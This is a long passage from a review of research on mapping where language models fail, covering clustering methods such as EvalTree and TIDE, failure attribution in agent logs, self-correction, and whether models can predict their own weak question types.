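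Some of the listed weaknesses were wrong or slight. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solved 48.7% of the MATH problems that the researchers had set aside. Its TextDiff profile listed matrices and determinants as a weakness, but the model solved 60% of those problems, above its average. Its EvalTree profile listed working with different numeral systems, where the model solved 46.5%, only 2.2 points below its average.

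Nobody knows all the weaknesses of a real model, so accuracy on fresh questions can't show whether a list has missed one. Zeng and colleagues therefore made up results for an imaginary model. They wrote ten weaknesses for MATH, such as solving polynomial equations with Vieta's formulas (which relate an equation's coefficients to its solutions). They then generated random grades, giving the model a 70% chance of a right answer on questions that involved none of them. In the version with the sharpest contrast, each weakness a question involved multiplied that chance by 0.2, which left 14% with one weakness and less than 3% with two.

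The researchers then compared each method's list with the planted one. *Precision* is the share of the questions covered by the listed weaknesses that involve a planted weakness, averaged over the list. *Recall* is the share of the questions with a planted weakness that the list covers, averaged over the planted weaknesses. *F1* combines the two and is high only if both are high. Lists of ten weaknesses scored as follows in the version with the sharpest contrast:

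| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

QualEval's recall is less impressive because one of its entries, "employing logical reasoning and problem-solving strategies", describes almost any mathematics problem. A list with the single entry "mathematics" would also have perfect recall. For the planted weakness on Vieta's formulas, EvalTree's entry mentioned the formulas, while TextDiff's was a broader one on polynomials and their roots.

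Every score here relies on GPT-4o mini's judgement of which questions a weakness covers. TextDiff came second despite the advantage of selecting its entries with the same procedure that the researchers used for scoring. To find 20 weaknesses on MATH, TextDiff cost about 20 times as much in language-model use as EvalTree, and QualEval cost about eight times as much.

Faulty grades can distort the results of any of these methods. In Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. EvalTree found a group of requests on sensitive subjects where GPT-4 ranked well below some much weaker models. Many of these requests were toxic. When only one of the two answers was toxic, voters preferred it 86.8% of the time in this group, compared with 50.9% across the benchmark. GPT-4's apparent weakness probably came from refusing toxic requests, as its developers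 would have wanted.

### TIDE

EvalTree groups questions by the skills they seem to require, but questions that require similar skills can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the grades to decide how to divide the questions. GPT-5.2 reads the questions in a group with their reference answers and proposes ten ways to divide them, for example by the number of reasoning steps or by whether they require outside knowledge. It then sorts the questions by each proposal, without seeing any tested model's answers. A formula compares the ten divisions with the grades and picks one, and the process repeats inside each new group.

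The formula gives a higher score to divisions that separate the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong. If a model's accuracy in a group is *p*, the variance of its grades is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when half of the answers are right. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, so the variance is 0.25. Dividing the questions into two halves with accuracies of 90% and 10% reduces the variance to 0.09 in each half, a gain of 0.16. Dividing them into two halves that both have an accuracy of 50% gains nothing, even if the descriptions of the halves sound sensible. The formula also gives a higher score to divisions that show differences between models, and a lower score to those that leave one group much smaller than the rest.

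Chen and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on four benchmarks. They built each tree from 1,500 questions and used another 1,500 to measure how far each model's accuracy on its weak types fell below its overall accuracy. With TIDE, the drop was largest in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The table gives the drops in percentage points, averaged over the five models.

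| Benchmark | TextDiff | QualEval | EvalTree | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 1.1 | 0.8 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 14.4 | 24.8 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 1.2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 14.8 |

TIDE's advantage is large on every benchmark except MMLU-Pro. EvalTree has the higher average there because of one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, where EvalTree's drop was 12 points and TIDE's was 1.4. For some of the weak types TIDE finds, accuracy is only slightly below the model's overall accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 got 86.2% of MMLU-Pro right overall and 84.6% on its weak types, a difference too small to help anyone decide whether to trust an answer.

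TIDE's ranking of weak types, from worst to least bad, mostly held on the new questions. The rank correlation between the old and new orders, where 1 means an identical order, was at least 0.70 for every model and benchmark. EvalTree's correlations ranged from −0.87 to 1. However, TIDE had more information, because it used the grades of all five models to build each tree.

When the researchers chose at random among GPT-5.2's proposals, the drop shrank from 13.6 points to 1.5. GPT-5.2 could easily suggest sensible types of question, but the researchers needed the grades to find the types that the models got wrong.

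A weak type in a TIDE profile can be one that every model finds hard. Chen and colleagues argue that TIDE distinguishes a model's own weaknesses from such questions, because a group that every model fails has nothing left to divide. But the formula would still favour the division that isolated that group. If all five models failed one half of the questions and solved the other half, separating the halves would reduce the variance to zero, the largest gain possible.

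Comparing two models on the same type of question shows more about how each one differs. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were only a point apart on MMLU-Pro, but GPT-5.4 got 61.9% of the anatomical structure questions right, while Claude got 81.0%. On contract law, GPT-5.4 led by 88.9% to 77.8%. These percentages could come from as few as 21 anatomy questions and nine contract law questions. If so, the models differed by four answers on anatomy and one on contract law.

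### Teaching the list to people

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues used descriptions written by a language model to teach people when GPT-3.5-turbo tends to fail on MMLU. The lessons didn't make people more accurate when they answered questions with GPT-3.5-turbo's assistance. Stringham and colleagues wanted to know why. They had already found weak categories in MMLU that could be taught, so they next checked whether automatic methods could find them.

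The researchers ran four methods on several models' failures and compared the descriptions with the weak categories they already knew. OpenAI's o3-mini rated each match from 1 to 5. By the researchers' own reading, a description rated 4 was generally detailed enough to teach from, while one rated 3 often left out something important. In the simplest method, GPT-4o read all the failed questions and described what they shared. Its descriptions averaged from 2.9 to 4.5, depending on the model and benchmark. IntegrAI, the method from the 2023 study, first groups questions by similarity of meaning and then has a language model describe each group. Its descriptions never averaged more than 3.25, so poor descriptions may be one reason the original lessons failed.

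This result does not directly contradict Zeng and colleagues' finding that EvalTree's clustering beat simply asking a model, because EvalTree was not among the four methods and the ratings measure only recall. Each known category gets the rating of the description closest to it, so wrong descriptions don't lower the ratings. In Zeng and colleagues' test, TextDiff also had high recall but fell behind on precision. The simplest method also got its best rating on an easy case, mathematics in MMLU, where every subject counted as weak and GPT-4o could do well by naming branches of mathematics.

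Stringham and colleagues then repeated the teaching experiment, this time measuring whether people could predict when the model would fail. The 20 participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. They looked at 20 MMLU questions and decided for each whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then studied the descriptions from the 2023 experiment and went through the same questions again. Eighteen did better the second time, and the average improvement was large compared with the variation between people (Cohen's *d* of 0.88).

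The benefit depended on the subject. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. The descriptions didn't mention moral scenarios, but they listed sociology as a subject on which the model does well, and participants seem to have treated moral questions as sociology. A correct description can therefore mislead people who apply it to the wrong questions.

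Some of the improvement in participants' predictions may have little to do with the model's weaknesses. There was no control group, and participants saw the same questions twice, so practice could have helped. One of the largest gains, from 0% to 63%, was on questions that matched none of the descriptions, which participants could hardly have recognised before reading them. Better predictions also may not lead to better answers, since a person who expects the model to get a question wrong may not know the right answer.

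### Choosing training data

Developers can use a list of weak types to decide what to train a model on next. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 128 problems and solutions aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree had found in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then trained Llama on them. Llama's accuracy on MATH rose from 48.7% to 52.4%, about 2.5 times the gain from training on 128 general math problems.

*SwS* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses software to record which problems a model keeps getting wrong during a first round of training. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then identifies the concepts in those problems and writes new problems, with more for the categories where the failure rate is higher. The paper calls this method "self-aware", though the model being trained doesn't examine itself. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on eight mathematics benchmarks after training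 on the original problems and 40,000 new ones, compared with 46.7% after the same number of training steps on the original problems alone. The gain could come from targeting weak types, from having many more problems, or from both.

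## Can a model find and explain its own mistakes?

The methods in the previous section all start from answers that somebody has already graded. A model that made its own error profile without help would have to find its errors first. This work, often called "failure analysis", involves three separate tasks: noticing that an answer is wrong, locating the step where it went wrong, and naming the cause.

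An error that the model doesn't notice never enters its record. This would do little harm if the model missed the same share of errors on every type of question, because ranking the types by error rate would still give the same order. If the share varies between types, the order can reverse. In the earlier six-type example, the model got 10% of type A questions and 50% of type E questions wrong. If it noticed 80% of its errors on A but only 10% on E, its record would show error rates of 8% on A and 5% on E, so E, its weakest type, would look safer than A. This could easily happen, because a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question often lacks the knowledge to check the answer too.

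The location and cause of a mistake matter most when a question requires several skills. If a model fails a word problem about loan interest, it may have misread the terms of the loan or miscalculated. If it misread the terms but attributes the mistake to arithmetic, its profile will record the error under the wrong skill. The model will later flag sums it can do, but not flag contracts it may misread.

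### Noticing an error

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can tell when they have failed. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor. The 100 programming tasks came from SWE-bench Pro and required changes to about four files on average. Automatic tests determined whether each finished change, called a patch, worked.

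The researchers asked a separate copy of each of three models from late 2025 to estimate the chance of success. Before the task, the copy could read the code but not run or change it. At three points during the task, it saw the work so far. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, with either ordinary instructions or instructions to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after bug search | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after bug search |
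|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Every estimate was far too high. An ordinary review was slightly worse at separating good patches from bad ones than a forecast made before any work had begun, although the reviewer had more information. All three models showed this difference, but it could be due to chance. For Claude, the 95% confidence intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 before the task and 0.42 to 0.67 after it.

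Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one task, the forecast was a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing the patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

Searching for bugs gave the best calibration for all three models. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates almost equally on patches that worked (11 points) and patches that failed (12 points), so it became more pessimistic without getting better at spotting failures. Gemini lowered its estimates by 18 points on patches that failed and 5 on patches that worked, and Claude by 16 and 8. With so few tasks, neither model's difference was statistically significant.

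A model that relied on ordinary reviews to record its failures would miss most of them. Of the ordinary reviews of failed patches, 72% gave the patch at least a 70% chance of success. The bug search reduced that share to 45%.

Estimates made during the task were not much more informative. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much when Claude succeeded as when it failed. Gemini was a partial exception because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

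Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that three older models differed widely in how many of their own errors they recognised. Each model answered 500 school mathematics problems and then judged the solutions it had got wrong. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of them as incorrect, DeepSeek-Chat 57%, and Claude 3 Haiku 10%. But Li showed the models only wrong solutions, so a model that called everything incorrect would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5 may therefore have scored high because it tends to call solutions incorrect whether or not they are.

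Claude 3 Haiku could also fix errors without noticing them. When Li asked it to check its work and correct any errors, it fixed 29% of them, almost three times the share it had recognised. It may simply have solved those problems again and got them right the second time.

### The same error from someone else

People often spot mistakes in other people's work more easily than in their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether this is true of language models by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Tsui measured the *blind spot*, the proportional drop in the model's correction rate when the error was in its own reply instead of the user's message.

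Across 14 openly available models that don't reason before replying, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. It was 97% for Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics, so the model could correct errors in a user's message but almost never corrected the same errors in its own reply. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or did slightly better on errors in their own replies.

The blind spot seems to be largely a habit the models learned in training. Tsui found that the example conversations used to train ordinary chat models rarely contain corrections, while those used for reasoning models contain many. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average, without further training.

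Showing a model its old answers as if someone else had written them may help less than this suggests, because the test used errors that the models had not made themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study also received each patch as another agent's work, but were still far too confident.

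In a smaller test by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini each estimated the chance of success for real patches from both models on 25 tasks. Both rated GPT's patches higher. GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance on average and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT's higher ratings for its own patches may therefore reflect their quality rather than favouritism, since GPT succeeded more often than Gemini across the full set of tasks.

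### Locating the faulty step

A model that has been told its result is wrong still has to find where the work went wrong, which Tyen and colleagues identified in 2024 as an obstacle to self-correction. Much of the recent research concerns *failure attribution*, in which a language model reads the log of a failed task and identifies the agent and the step responsible. The logs usually come from other systems, so the results show how well models locate errors in general rather than their own.

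Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the first benchmark for this, called Who&When, using logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Their best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report these shares of correctly identified steps on the same benchmark:

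| Model | Short logs (9 steps on average) | Long logs (29 steps on average) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |

These results are well above random guessing, which would find the step about 11% of the time in a log of nine steps and 3% in a log of 29, but they are too low for a dependable record. The differences between models are less certain, because the percentages for long logs are consistent with a test of only 28 such logs. If so, Opus 4.8 found the step in four more long logs than GPT-5.6 Sol.

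Zheng and colleagues also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal computations as input, to pick out the faulty step. On the short logs, probes of seven small open models were right 37% to 48% of the time, while the models' own best answers were right 11% to 24% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models contain information about the error that is missing from their answers. The comparison favours the probes, though, because they were trained on logs with the faulty step marked and could have picked up regularities such as which steps usually fail. A classifier trained only on the step numbers and agent names would show how much of the result such regularities explain.

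Some of the difficulty comes from the logs, because Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs with complete logs and found that its standard method located the faulty step in 30% of them. This fell to 17% when the agents' inputs and the description of the system were removed. A model's record of its own failures would have a further disadvantage, since the model often wouldn't know the correct answer. When the method wasn't given the correct answer, its accuracy on the complete logs fell from 30% to 26%.

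Even experts don't always agree on which step is at fault. Before they discussed their differences, the experts who labelled these 220 runs had an agreement score of 0.64 on the step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rechecked 29 cases from Who&When and doubted the official label in 14. GPT-5 chose the labelled step 53% of the time in the clear cases and 7% in the doubtful ones. In nine of the doubtful cases, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each of which could have failed for its own reason. Some failures therefore have no single faulty step to record, and models are better at locating errors than the overall scores suggest.

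Models tend to locate errors in their own reasoning too late in the text. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports this for reasoning written as continuous text, using other models' judgements as the standard. Dividing the reasoning into separate steps made the errors easier to locate. Locating errors too late could predictably distort an error profile. For example, a model that misreads a question and then does the wrong calculation will tend to identify the calculation as the error, not the misreading.

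Wrong guesses about where an error occurred can also make it harder to fix. Li gave each model its own guess about where its solution had gone wrong. With this hint, the share of errors corrected fell from 27% to 15% for GPT-3.5 and from 29% to 13% for Claude 3 Haiku. DeepSeek-Chat corrected eight of its 30 errors with a hint and five without, although Li writes that the hints hurt all three models.

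### Naming the cause

Hou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Like Humans*, designed a system called MARS that turns failures into written advice. It skips the task of noticing errors, because it starts with questions that a benchmark has already marked wrong. A language model, the analyser, receives each question with the correct answer, the wrong answer and the reasoning behind it. It then fills in five fields:

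- the question type, such as factual, conceptual or calculation;
- the topics, such as algebra or thermodynamics;
- the error type, which must be one of six: conceptual misunderstanding, calculation error, misreading, incomplete analysis, wrongly eliminating an option, or a gap in knowledge;
- the root cause, in a sentence or so;
- the exact step where the reasoning went wrong.

If several errors occur together, the analyser must choose the earliest. MARS then groups the failures by question type and topic, and a language model writes advice for each group. For seven failures on calculation questions in algebra and number theory, the advice was to define all the variables, consider every whole-number solution and check each one against the conditions. MARS adds the advice to the instructions for new questions, giving more weight to larger groups.

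Hou and colleagues tested MARS on six benchmarks with four prompting methods. In the full version, they tried several forms of the advice on a separate set of questions and kept the best one for each category. Accuracy rose in all 24 combinations. When GPT-3.5-turbo reasoned step by step, for example, its accuracy rose from 65.8% to 70.5% on MMLU and from 16.4% to 22.2% on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o improved from 30.8% to 33.6% on Omni-MATH, which contains olympiad problems.

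Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. The largest, 15.8 points, was on MMLU with a method in which the model criticises and revises its own answers. On its own, that method had reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 64.0% to 48.8%, and MARS brought it back to 64.6%. On GPQA, where each question has four options, 22.2% is still below the 25% expected from guessing. This may be because some replies contained no readable answer, a failure that none of the six error types would describe.

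Better scores also don't show that the stated causes were true. Advice to define the variables and check the solution could help with almost any algebra problem, whatever went wrong in the earlier ones. Gains on GPQA were similar when a different model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote the analyses, so the improvement doesn't depend on a model having special insight into its own errors. A better test of the diagnoses would compare MARS with advice of the same length based on shuffled causes. If the shuffled version worked equally well, the diagnoses would not explain the higher scores.

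A model's explanation of its mistakes can fit the facts without making the model more reliable. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three short texts about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. DeepSeek V4 got 23% of the matches right, compared with 33% expected from guessing, but its average confidence was 88%. After Lee revealed the answers, 68 of its 114 explanations mentioned stereotypes. This was a reasonable diagnosis, since the model had usually assigned the teenager's formal text to an adult. But the model gave this explanation only after learning the answers, and its high confidence beforehand did not indicate that it was likely to be wrong. The study used only three texts, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

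### Testing a stated cause

A straightforward test is to have experts label the same errors without seeing the model's labels, then compare the two sets. The comparison should allow for chance agreement and for disagreement among the experts. Li didn't make this comparison when the three models classified their own errors. GPT-3.5 labelled 62% of its errors as miscalculations and DeepSeek-Chat only 22%, which Li took as evidence that stronger models make "deeper" errors. But either model could have mislabelled its errors, and the percentages could have come from as few as eight or nine errors per model.

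Another test is to fix the cause the model names and see which errors disappear. Suppose a model attributes 40 of its 100 failures to miscalculation, and a developer gives it a calculator. If 36 of those 40 failures disappear, but only four of the other 60, the labels were mostly right. If 16 of the 40 and 24 of the 60 disappear instead, the score improves by just as much, but the calculator has fixed 40% of each group, so the labels did not identify the failures it could fix. The developer should also rerun the failed questions without the calculator, because some will come out right by luck.

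Ma and colleagues came close to this test with DoVer, which checks one failure at a time. GPT-4o ran a team of agents, read the logs of the failed runs and suggested what had gone wrong in each attempt. DoVer then changed the instructions or plan at the suspected step and reran the task from there three times. The researchers counted an explanation as validated if at least two of these runs succeeded, and as refuted if the agents carried out the change but made little or no progress.

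Across three sets of web-research tasks, DoVer tested 234 explanations. It validated 49, partly validated 16 and refuted almost as many as it validated, 46. The other 123 were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't follow the new instructions. In one refuted case, GPT-4o blamed an agent for failing to find a file that the agent had already opened. DoVer told the agent to open the file, the agent did so, and the task failed again.

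Even a validated explanation may not be the only correct one, because Ma and colleagues found that different changes could fix the same failed task. A change might also work by giving the agents a better plan rather than correcting the original mistake. The researchers read the logs from some of the inconclusive cases themselves and found that the web-browsing agent had no tool for jumping to the bottom of a page and couldn't process PDF files. After they fixed both problems, DoVer could solve three of the cases. To confirm the diagnosis fully, they would also need to show that the fixes made little difference to failures that involved neither long pages nor PDFs.

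## Can a model say in advance which question types it gets wrong?

A model that is poor at diagnosing individual failures might still know roughly which types of question it gets wrong. Similarly, a student can know they are bad at geometry without being able to explain any one wrong answer. In November 2026, Kim and Moon published the most direct test of this so far, using questions about images.

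### Thirteen types of visual question

Kim and Moon tested 33 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Of these, 27 were open and six were proprietary, including GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They took 12,855 questions from 19 benchmarks and sorted them into 13 types, such as counting objects, reading text, finding a small detail in a large photo, and answering college-level questions that come with a picture.

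Before a model answered any of these questions, the researchers asked it to predict its accuracy on one type at a time. They used the prompt described earlier, with a short definition and two example questions, and averaged the model's predictions across three wordings. In a second format, they showed the model two types and asked which it would do better on. They asked about each pair six times, with each type first in three of the prompts.

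They scored only 11 of the 13 types. They dropped one because different models did best on different source benchmarks, and the other because the models' scores barely differed. They used a stricter standard for comparisons between types, which left seven types and 21 pairs. They also excluded one open model because fewer than 90% of its replies followed the required format, leaving 26.

### The overall level

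Of the 26 open models, 23 predicted a higher accuracy than they reached. On average they predicted 84% and got 72%.

The average overestimate rose from 11.5 to 16.4 points when Kim and Moon left out answers of 0%. Some models had answered 0% for many question types, often adding that they could not process images. Most of these answers came from three Mistral models, which do process images. Their claim that they could not may have come from text about older, text-only models, though nobody checked.

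The strongest proprietary models instead predicted lower accuracy than they achieved, by 12 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 18 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an overall accuracy of 86% and scored 87%, but its profile of accuracy by question type was misleading. It predicted its lowest accuracy on finding small details in large photos, where its 94% accuracy was among its highest. Anyone who used that profile to decide which answers to check would have checked answers that were nearly all correct.

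### The order of types

Kim and Moon scored each predicted order by comparing question types in pairs, giving more weight to pairs with a larger gap in accuracy. The open models correctly predicted which type they would do worse on in 52% of pairs, barely better than guessing. Ranking the types by the other open models' average accuracy was right for 94% of pairs, and none of the 26 models matched that with its own predictions. More accurate models were no better at predicting their weaker types than less accurate ones.

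When asked directly which of two types they would do better on, the models did even worse, with 42% correct. They named the type listed first in 67% of their answers. Each pair appeared in both orders, so that tendency alone would only pull the score towards 50%, and something else must have pushed the models towards the wrong type. In each of the ten pairs with the largest gaps, more models chose the type they were worse at than the one they were better at.

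The models' predictions were wrong in a common direction. On average, they predicted accuracy 7 points higher on question types that depend on reasoning, such as visual mathematics and college-level questions, than on types that depend on seeing, such as counting and reading text. Their actual accuracy was 10 points higher on the types that depend on seeing.

Some models scored far from chance, even though the average was close to it. Gemma-4-31B got 64% of pairs right, while Qwen3.8-27B got only 21% right, so its order was nearly backwards. With reasoning turned on, Gemma rose to 78% and Qwen to 56%. Qwen still rated searching for small details as its weakest type, although it scored higher on that type than its average across types.

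Claude Haiku 5.5 was the only proprietary model that beat the ranking based on other models, by 85% to 70%. But when the researchers asked it directly which of two types it would do better on, it was right 49% of the time, which is about chance. If Haiku could identify its weak types, that ability should have helped it on both tests. With 32 models in the comparison, one good score could also be luck.

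### Blurred images and crowded photos

Kim and Moon also asked how accuracy would change as images got worse. They reduced the resolution in steps, down to 1/32 of the original width and height. They also added blur, compression, noise, and grey blocks that hid part of the picture, each at five strengths. For counting, they used photos with increasing numbers of objects, from 1–3 up to 21–50. At each level, the models saw three example questions and predicted their accuracy on 100 more.

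All 27 open models underestimated how much their accuracy would drop on crowded photos. For 22 of them, the predicted accuracy on photos with 21–50 objects was within five points of the prediction for photos with 1–3 objects.

The models overestimated how much blur would lower their scores. Of the 25 that Kim and Moon could analyse, 24 predicted a clear drop, and 23 predicted a larger drop than occurred, often a drop to zero. Many of the questions were multiple choice, so a model that could see nothing would still guess some answers correctly. Part of the error therefore comes from failing to account for correct guesses rather than from misjudging how well the model sees.

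In every condition, the average drop among the other open models predicted nearly every model's drop better than the model's own forecast did. The best proprietary models came close to matching that average. On blur, compression, noise and hidden areas, GPT-6.1 Terra's predicted drops were 2 points further from the truth than the average was, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's were 3 points further, compared with 15 for the typical open model. Sonnet's predictions clearly beat the average on counting, because its performance fell much less on crowded photos than the open models' did.

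Reasoning also cut average error under these conditions, from 32 points to 9 for Qwen3.8-27B but only from 37 to 29 for Gemma-4-31B.

### Are two examples enough?

One could reasonably object that a name, a sentence and two examples don't tell a model what the test will contain. "Solving math problems that depend on a figure" covers both reading a clock and competition geometry. The examples could also mislead. Kim and Moon put the questions in a random order and used the first two short ones. For the college-level type, one example was a question about which letter in a picture represents oxygen. GLM-4.6V-Flash, the model discussed earlier, predicted 88% on that type and got 57%. Easy examples may be one reason the models predicted such high scores on reasoning.

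The choice of examples affected the scores. With four other sets of examples, the predictions were right for 58% to 68% of pairs instead of 52%, and listing all 13 types in a single prompt gave 62%. So 52% probably understates what these models know. The higher scores are still much closer to chance than to 94%, and in every version at most two models reached the standard set by the other models' average.

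The models also made little use of the examples as evidence about themselves. Their average prediction was about 84% whether the researchers showed them examples they had got right or examples they had got wrong.

The 94% standard is hard to meet for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge, because it comes from other models' results on the same questions, while the model making the prediction has only a description. A person who read only the prompt would not reach 94% either. A fairer comparison would be a forecaster with the same prompt and no results, and one of Kim and Moon's variations comes close to that. They asked each model about "a typical vision-language model" instead of itself. The answers picked the model's own harder type in 59% of pairs, compared with 52% when the model predicted its own accuracy. The improvement is small, so the short descriptions probably do limit what anyone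 could predict from them.

On counting questions, most models predicted almost the same accuracy for photos of three objects as for photos of thirty. This failure is harder to excuse, because three examples are enough to make it obvious that the number of objects varies.

### Text models and school subjects

A model's errors could be harder for it to predict on images than on text, because it may misread a picture without any sign that it has done so, and its training text probably contains more discussion of how language models do at law or algebra than at judging distance. Results on text are mixed, with models predicting their overall accuracy better than they rank question types by accuracy.

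In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 text models to predict their accuracy on 20 subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, without any record of past answers. They compared these predictions with the models' results in sessions of 50 questions. The overall error is the average prediction minus the average accuracy. The shape error measures how far predicted and actual accuracy differ, subject by subject, after subtracting the average from each. The table shows both errors, in percentage points, for five of the models.

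| Model | Actual accuracy | Overall error | Shape error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | +0.8 | 19.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | −5.9 | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.4% | −22.5 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.8% | −68.2 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.6% | +25.1 | 25.4 |

Several models estimated their accuracy well, and GPT-5.4 was within a point. The pattern across all 18 models resembles the one for images. The nine models that got at least 90% right all rated themselves too low, and seven of the other nine rated themselves too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average prediction was about 25%, the score expected from random guessing on four-option questions. It may have defaulted to that figure because it had no results to go on, rather than estimating its own accuracy.

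The shape errors can't show whether GPT-5.5 knew which subjects were harder for it. With 50 questions spread over 20 subjects, a subject's "actual accuracy" in a session comes from two or three answers, so it varies widely by chance. A model that was right 92.8% of the time on every subject, and predicted exactly that for each, would have a perfect profile but still a shape error of about 11 points. GPT-5.5's was 10.6. Yin and colleagues also warn that a profile with the same number in every row can score well on their main measure, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy.

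Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured the order more directly. They tested nine text models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on several behaviours, including how accuracy varies between subjects. They scored each model by the correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect straight-line match. A model that gives every subject the same number scores 0.

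When a model had only a description of the subject, its predictions of its own accuracy barely correlated with the results (0.06). Asking the model which of two subjects it would do better on raised the correlation to 0.29. Kim and Moon found the opposite, with direct choices doing worse than separate predictions, so neither way of asking is reliably better. The average accuracy of other models correlated with the results at 0.83.

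When Blandfort and Pawar also showed the models the exact questions on which they would be scored, the correlation rose to 0.43. This bears on the objection about short descriptions, because the prompt now showed exactly what each type contained. The extra detail helped a great deal, but the predictions were still much worse than predictions based on other models' results would have been. The task also differs from stating an error profile, because a model that sees the questions can judge each one, while a profile has to cover questions that nobody has written yet.

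Better self-knowledge in text models mostly means a better sense of their overall accuracy. No text result here is nearly as accurate as looking up how other models did. The image and text studies use different scores, so we can't compare 52% of pairs on images with a correlation of 0.06 on text to tell which kind of model knows its weak question types better.

### Questions that need two skills

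Real questions often belong to two types at once. Suppose a model gets 90% of sums right and interprets 80% of contract clauses correctly. If the failures are independent, it should correctly answer about 72% of questions that need both skills. A model that correctly predicts its accuracy on each type might still get the prediction wrong for questions that combine them.

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested both abilities on 16 models from eight organisations. The first experiment used 5,000 multiple-choice questions, written by language models, in eight areas including arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social situations. Each question came in several formats. In one, the model just answered, and in another it bet between 1 and 10 points on its answer. In others, it could skip the question for a guaranteed point, choose between an easier and a harder question, or call on a tool or an expert. Wang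 concludes that the models' knowledge of their strong and weak areas was better than chance but far from complete.

The evidence for this is weak. The main measure is the difference between a model's accuracy when it bets and its accuracy when it just answers, which averages 17 points. Wang interprets this difference as overconfidence, but the calculation leaves out the size of the bets. It also takes the absolute value of the difference, so the result can never be negative.

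A more relevant check is whether the different formats identify the same questions as hard for a model. For the eight models with enough data, the average correlation between formats ranged from −0.06 to 0.36 and was below 0.2 for seven of them. Kim and Moon had models rank the areas before seeing the questions, but none of these formats did. It's plausible that models have partial knowledge of single areas, but this experiment doesn't establish how much.

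The third experiment is more convincing. It used tasks that combine two areas. In a new conversation, each model rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it would answer correctly. In the larger version, with 112 tasks covering all 28 pairs of areas, every model's average confidence was above 73% and its accuracy was below 54%.

Errors were largest for tasks that combined language with social situations and smallest for tasks that combined procedures with social situations. Tasks that combined language with questions about time also had some of the smallest errors, so no single area accounted for the errors.

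In the larger version, Wang also calculates that the prediction error is 43 to 76 points higher on combined tasks than on single areas. That may overstate the difference. A model that predicts 50% on one task will be 50 points off whether it succeeds or fails, while a prediction for a whole area can match the average exactly.

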